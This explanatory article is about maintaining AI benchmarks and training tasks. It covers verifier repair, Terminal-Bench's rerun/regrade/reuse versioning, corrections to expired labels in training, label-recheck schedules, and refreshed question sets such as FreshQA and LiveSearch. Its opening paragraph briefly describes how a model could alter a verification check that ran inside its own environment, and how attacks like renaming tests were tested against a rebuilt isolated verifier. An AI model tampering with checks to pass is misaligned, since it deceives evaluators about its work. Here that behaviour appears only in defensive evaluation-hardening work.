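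The replay had been vulnerable because it ran inside the environment the model had edited, so the model could also alter the check. Cuadron and Gupta rebuilt the verifier to run in a separate container that receives only the project's saved history. They also tried attacks against it, such as renaming tests and altering histories, and these scored zero.

Repaired environments were less likely to survive later checks. At the last stage with separate counts, 94 of the 167 repaired environments remained (56%), compared with 200 of the 225 that had passed on the first try (89%). Some dropped out for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as an unclear task description. A replay also can't confirm that a repaired task still tests what it used to. In Bugs4Q-Robust, for example, seven restored bugs failed with a different error.

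### Rerun, regrade or reuse

After repairing a task, the maintainers have to decide which earlier results still count. In August 2026, Terminal-Bench adopted three-part version numbers, in which each part corresponds to a different amount of work. The examples below are invented and start from version 4.0.0.

| New version | What changed | Example | What happens to earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
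| 5.0.0 | What the agent sees or can use | A 2026 copy of Wikipedia replaces the 2018 copy that agents search | Rerun: agents attempt the task again |
| 4.1.0 | Only the verifier | The key changes from "China" to "India" | Regrade: the new verifier scores the saved responses |
| 4.0.1 | Nothing that should affect a score | The maintainers replace a dead link in the reference solution | Reuse: the old scores stand |

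In the first example, the saved responses show what agents wrote after reading the old pages, and no verifier can determine what they would have written after reading the new ones. In the second, the responses are still valid. If 12 of 16 say "India" and four say "China", changing the correct answer from "China" to "India" raises the score from 25% to 75% without any new model calls. In the third, the agents never saw the reference solution, so the dead link cannot have affected their work.

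The rules apply to each task separately, and the update to the benchmark as a whole is classed by the largest change among its tasks. Suppose an update to 100 tasks changes the environment in five, the tests in ten others and nothing important in the rest. The maintainers rerun the first five, regrade the next ten and reuse the other 85 results. If all tasks need about the same amount of model use, this takes about 5% of the model use of a full run.

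Some updates make all earlier results unusable. Terminal-Bench reports that its version 3.0 launched with 74 tasks. For version 4.0, the maintainers set the same eight-hour limit for every task, adjusted the available memory and processing power, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Because the new limits affected what agents could do on any task, the maintainers had to rerun all of them. One full run used 6.5 billion tokens with Claude Opus 5 and 21.6 billion with Claude Sonnet 5. At an invented average price of $1 per million tokens, those runs would cost $6,500 and $21,600.

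Regrading avoids this cost but only works if the earlier runs saved the right files. According to Harbor's *Regrade*, the manual for the software behind Terminal-Bench, the program copies the saved logs and files into a fresh environment and runs the new verifier there. It never starts the agent or alters the original result.

Maintainers have to rerun the task if the new verifier needs a file that nobody saved, or if it has to inspect the agent's live environment, which no longer exists. A developer who expects to correct verifiers later should therefore save more output than the current verifier needs.

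AusClinBench needed both methods for one question. Epstein had asked every question twice, once alone and once with the text of the relevant rule. After correcting the rheumatic fever key, he regraded the 28 saved answers to the question alone, and 18 became correct. (A nineteenth model had given the right number but also marked the question as unanswerable.) He could not regrade the other 28 answers because their prompt had contained the 2017 rule. He left them out of the results and didn't rerun them.

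He numbered this update 1.4.1, although the third number would mean "reuse" under Terminal-Bench's rules, so version numbers are hard to interpret without the project's own rules. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the rules for a collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks, uses a number and a letter, such as 2-A. The number rises whenever old and new results may not be comparable, but users need the changelog to find out whether regrading would be enough to make them comparable. The letter changes when users have to call the task differently.

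Terminal-Bench's third category also poses a drift risk because it includes pinning a dependency that had been free to change. If the dependency changed between March and June, agents tested in those two months had different environments under the same version number, and reusing both scores preserves that difference. The maintainers would need to know when the dependency changed and rerun any tests that used a version other than the pinned one.

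### A model update cannot be regraded

Replay checks, repairs and version numbers work equally well for training tasks, but recomputing the results does not. A developer can regrade the saved attempts from a training run and count the wrong rewards, but those rewards have already changed the model's weights. Every later attempt came from the changed model, so the developer can't use the corrected scores to work out what the model would have learned from a sound verifier.

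A developer can come closest to a rerun by going back to a copy of the model saved before the label expired and training again from there. If a label expired at step 400 of 1,000, the developer would repeat 600 steps. This is hardly worthwhile for one wrong fact, but it might be for a verifier that rewarded outdated code across thousands of tasks.

Continuing to train with the corrected label uses fewer resources, but it can fail if the model has stopped giving any other answer. Suppose training on the expired key has led the model to answer "China" in all eight attempts. The corrected key then gives every attempt a 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. If the model still says "India" occasionally, those answers will receive a large advantage and training can recover. Otherwise the developer has to supply the current answer another way, such as in a written example or through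 a search tool.

Stored preference pairs are easier to correct. In DPO, the responses and labels exist before training begins, so a developer can relabel the affected pairs and retrain without collecting new responses. The developer still has to pay for the new training run.

Developers should check training tasks before using them, because expired labels do damage that is harder to undo in training than in a benchmark. If they find an expired label in June, they can correct benchmark scores from March, but a model trained on that label in March keeps what it learned.

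### How often to check

Checking every label constantly would waste effort, since most never change. Take an invented set of 10,000 labels in which 7,000 never change, 2,000 change every five years on average and 1,000 change every year on average. If changes occur at random, the expected number of expired labels in a group of $N$ after $T$ years is

$$N\left(1 - e^{-\rho T}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the average number of changes per label per year. This is the same formula that Elbadry and colleagues used to score facts. After one year without checks, about 363 of the slower group ($\rho = 0.2$) and 632 of the faster group ($\rho = 1$) have expired, or 995 in total.

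If someone checks the faster group every quarter, only about 221 of its labels expire between checks. The two groups together then have about 584 expired labels just before the slower group's yearly check. The table compares this schedule with others, none of which includes checks of the 7,000 permanent labels.

| Faster group | Slower group | Checks per year | Expired just before the yearly check | Expired on average |
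|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Yearly | 3,000 | 995 | 555 |
| Quarterly | Yearly | 6,000 | 584 | 303 |
| Quarterly | Twice a year | 8,000 | 412 | 212 |
| Monthly | Yearly | 14,000 | 442 | 228 |

(For the third schedule, the fourth column gives the number just before each half-yearly check.)

If the faster group is already checked quarterly and the slower group yearly, checking the slower group twice a year leaves fewer expired labels than checking the faster group monthly, and it adds 2,000 checks a year rather than 8,000. If each check takes a person five minutes, the original schedule takes 500 hours a year.

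The average number of expired labels matters more for training, because a run can start at any point between checks. Benchmark maintainers can schedule checks just before a round of tests, when the most labels would otherwise be expired.

The result depends on sorting the labels correctly. If 1% of the 7,000 supposedly permanent labels can change, those 70 will never be checked. A reviewer can limit this risk by checking a random sample of the 7,000. If none of 300 sampled labels has expired, the expired share is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. The formula also assumes that labels change independently, which fails when one event changes many answers at once. After a reform like Vietnam's, a developer should recheck every address immediately, whatever the schedule.

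### Do updates spoil comparisons over time?

Epoch AI objects to frequent changes in benchmarks that aren't presented as live, such as OSWorld. When a repair makes an impossible task possible, later models score higher even if they are no more capable. Epoch AI praises the effort to correct errors but argues that the changes make comparisons over time less meaningful.

Terminal-Bench argues that developers can repair a benchmark and still compare results fairly. Each leaderboard belongs to one version of the benchmark. When a new version appears, the maintainers reuse, regrade or rerun the old results, in that order of preference. They also argue that leaving a benchmark broken is not a neutral choice, because people make decisions based on its scores.

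This reply is convincing when the maintainers have the saved outputs and can still run the old models. But a company may publish only its final score, and a provider may withdraw a model before the next version appears. The old score then can't be recomputed for the new version.

Running one model on both versions shows how much the update changes its score. Suppose an old model scored 60% on version 1 and a new model scores 70% on version 2. If the new model scores 64% on version 1, only four of the ten points are an improvement on the same tasks, and the other six come from the update. But one model is not enough to convert every old score, because an update can affect models differently, as Buchanan and colleagues found with Terminal-Bench 2.1.

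Leaving a benchmark unchanged doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If the answer key is out of date, a newer model can lose points for giving the current answer. If the benchmark uses a live website, the task can change even though the benchmark's files don't. Epoch AI's objection is strongest against changes made without a version number or an announcement, and in those cases version numbers and saved outputs would address most of that objection.

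### Question sets that change every week or every day

Some projects build updates into their design. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of questions that includes some about fast-changing facts and some with false premises. The questions stay largely the same, and the maintainers update the answers. On the project page, they promise a new version every week or on request, ask users to report outdated answers, and keep older versions available by date.

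The project has nearly kept to that schedule. A May 2025 copy of its page on Ecosyste.ms lists 54 versions over 62 weeks. The longest gap lasted almost seven weeks, from 18 December 2024 to 3 February 2025, and fast-changing answers could expire in that time.

FreshQA was still receiving updates in 2026. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) takes 432 questions from the 21 April 2026 version and removes 14 yes-or-no questions. Of the rest, 147 had answers that never change, 127 had slow-changing answers and 144 had fast-changing ones. It is unclear whether the weekly schedule has continued since then.

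The same experiment shows how to use a refreshed set fairly. The researchers told the models that the date was 21 April 2026, limited the search tool to pages from before that date, and graded against the answers from that day. Old versions are also worth keeping after their answers expire. The researchers used answers from earlier versions of FreshQA as plausible wrong answers to test whether agents would believe an unreliable search result.

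The project has updated its answers more often than its grader. In May 2025, its page still recommended a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the grader, because that version had agreed with people slightly more than the next one in a small test. An old grader is less of a problem here than it would be without an answer key, because it compares each response with an updated answer.

*LiveSearch* removes most of the manual work by storing a program for each question instead of an answer. For a question about a share's latest closing price, the program requests the price from a financial data service, selects the most recent trading day and formats the result. A scheduled job runs all the programs every day without a person or a language model. Each question is also labelled with how often its answer is expected to change, from daily to never.

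Every day's answers go into a dated file that nobody edits afterwards. If an answer is missing, the evaluation stops instead of using the previous day's value. The file also records the period each answer describes, because an unchanged answer may still be current. Of 109 questions tracked over three days in September 2026, 33 kept the same answer, and for 17 of those the service had supplied data for a newer period.

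The refresh affects which answers the judge accepts. When the researchers submitted one day's correct answers the next day, the judge rejected 66 of the 109 the first time and 68 the second, even though it allowed small numerical differences.

When the questions stay the same and each answer has a date, evaluators can also see changes that don't affect the average score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 57 out of 85 on both 14 and 16 September, but 11 answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. For some of these questions, the correct answer was the same on both dates, so the change came from the model or its searches, not the refresh.

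Programs like these need a reliable source of structured data, which exists for share prices but not for most of the questions in FreshQA. The service behind *LiveSearch* is proprietary, so outside researchers can use the dated answers but can't produce new ones. Someone would still have to maintain the programs, because they could fail or return wrong answers if the service changed its format or made an error.
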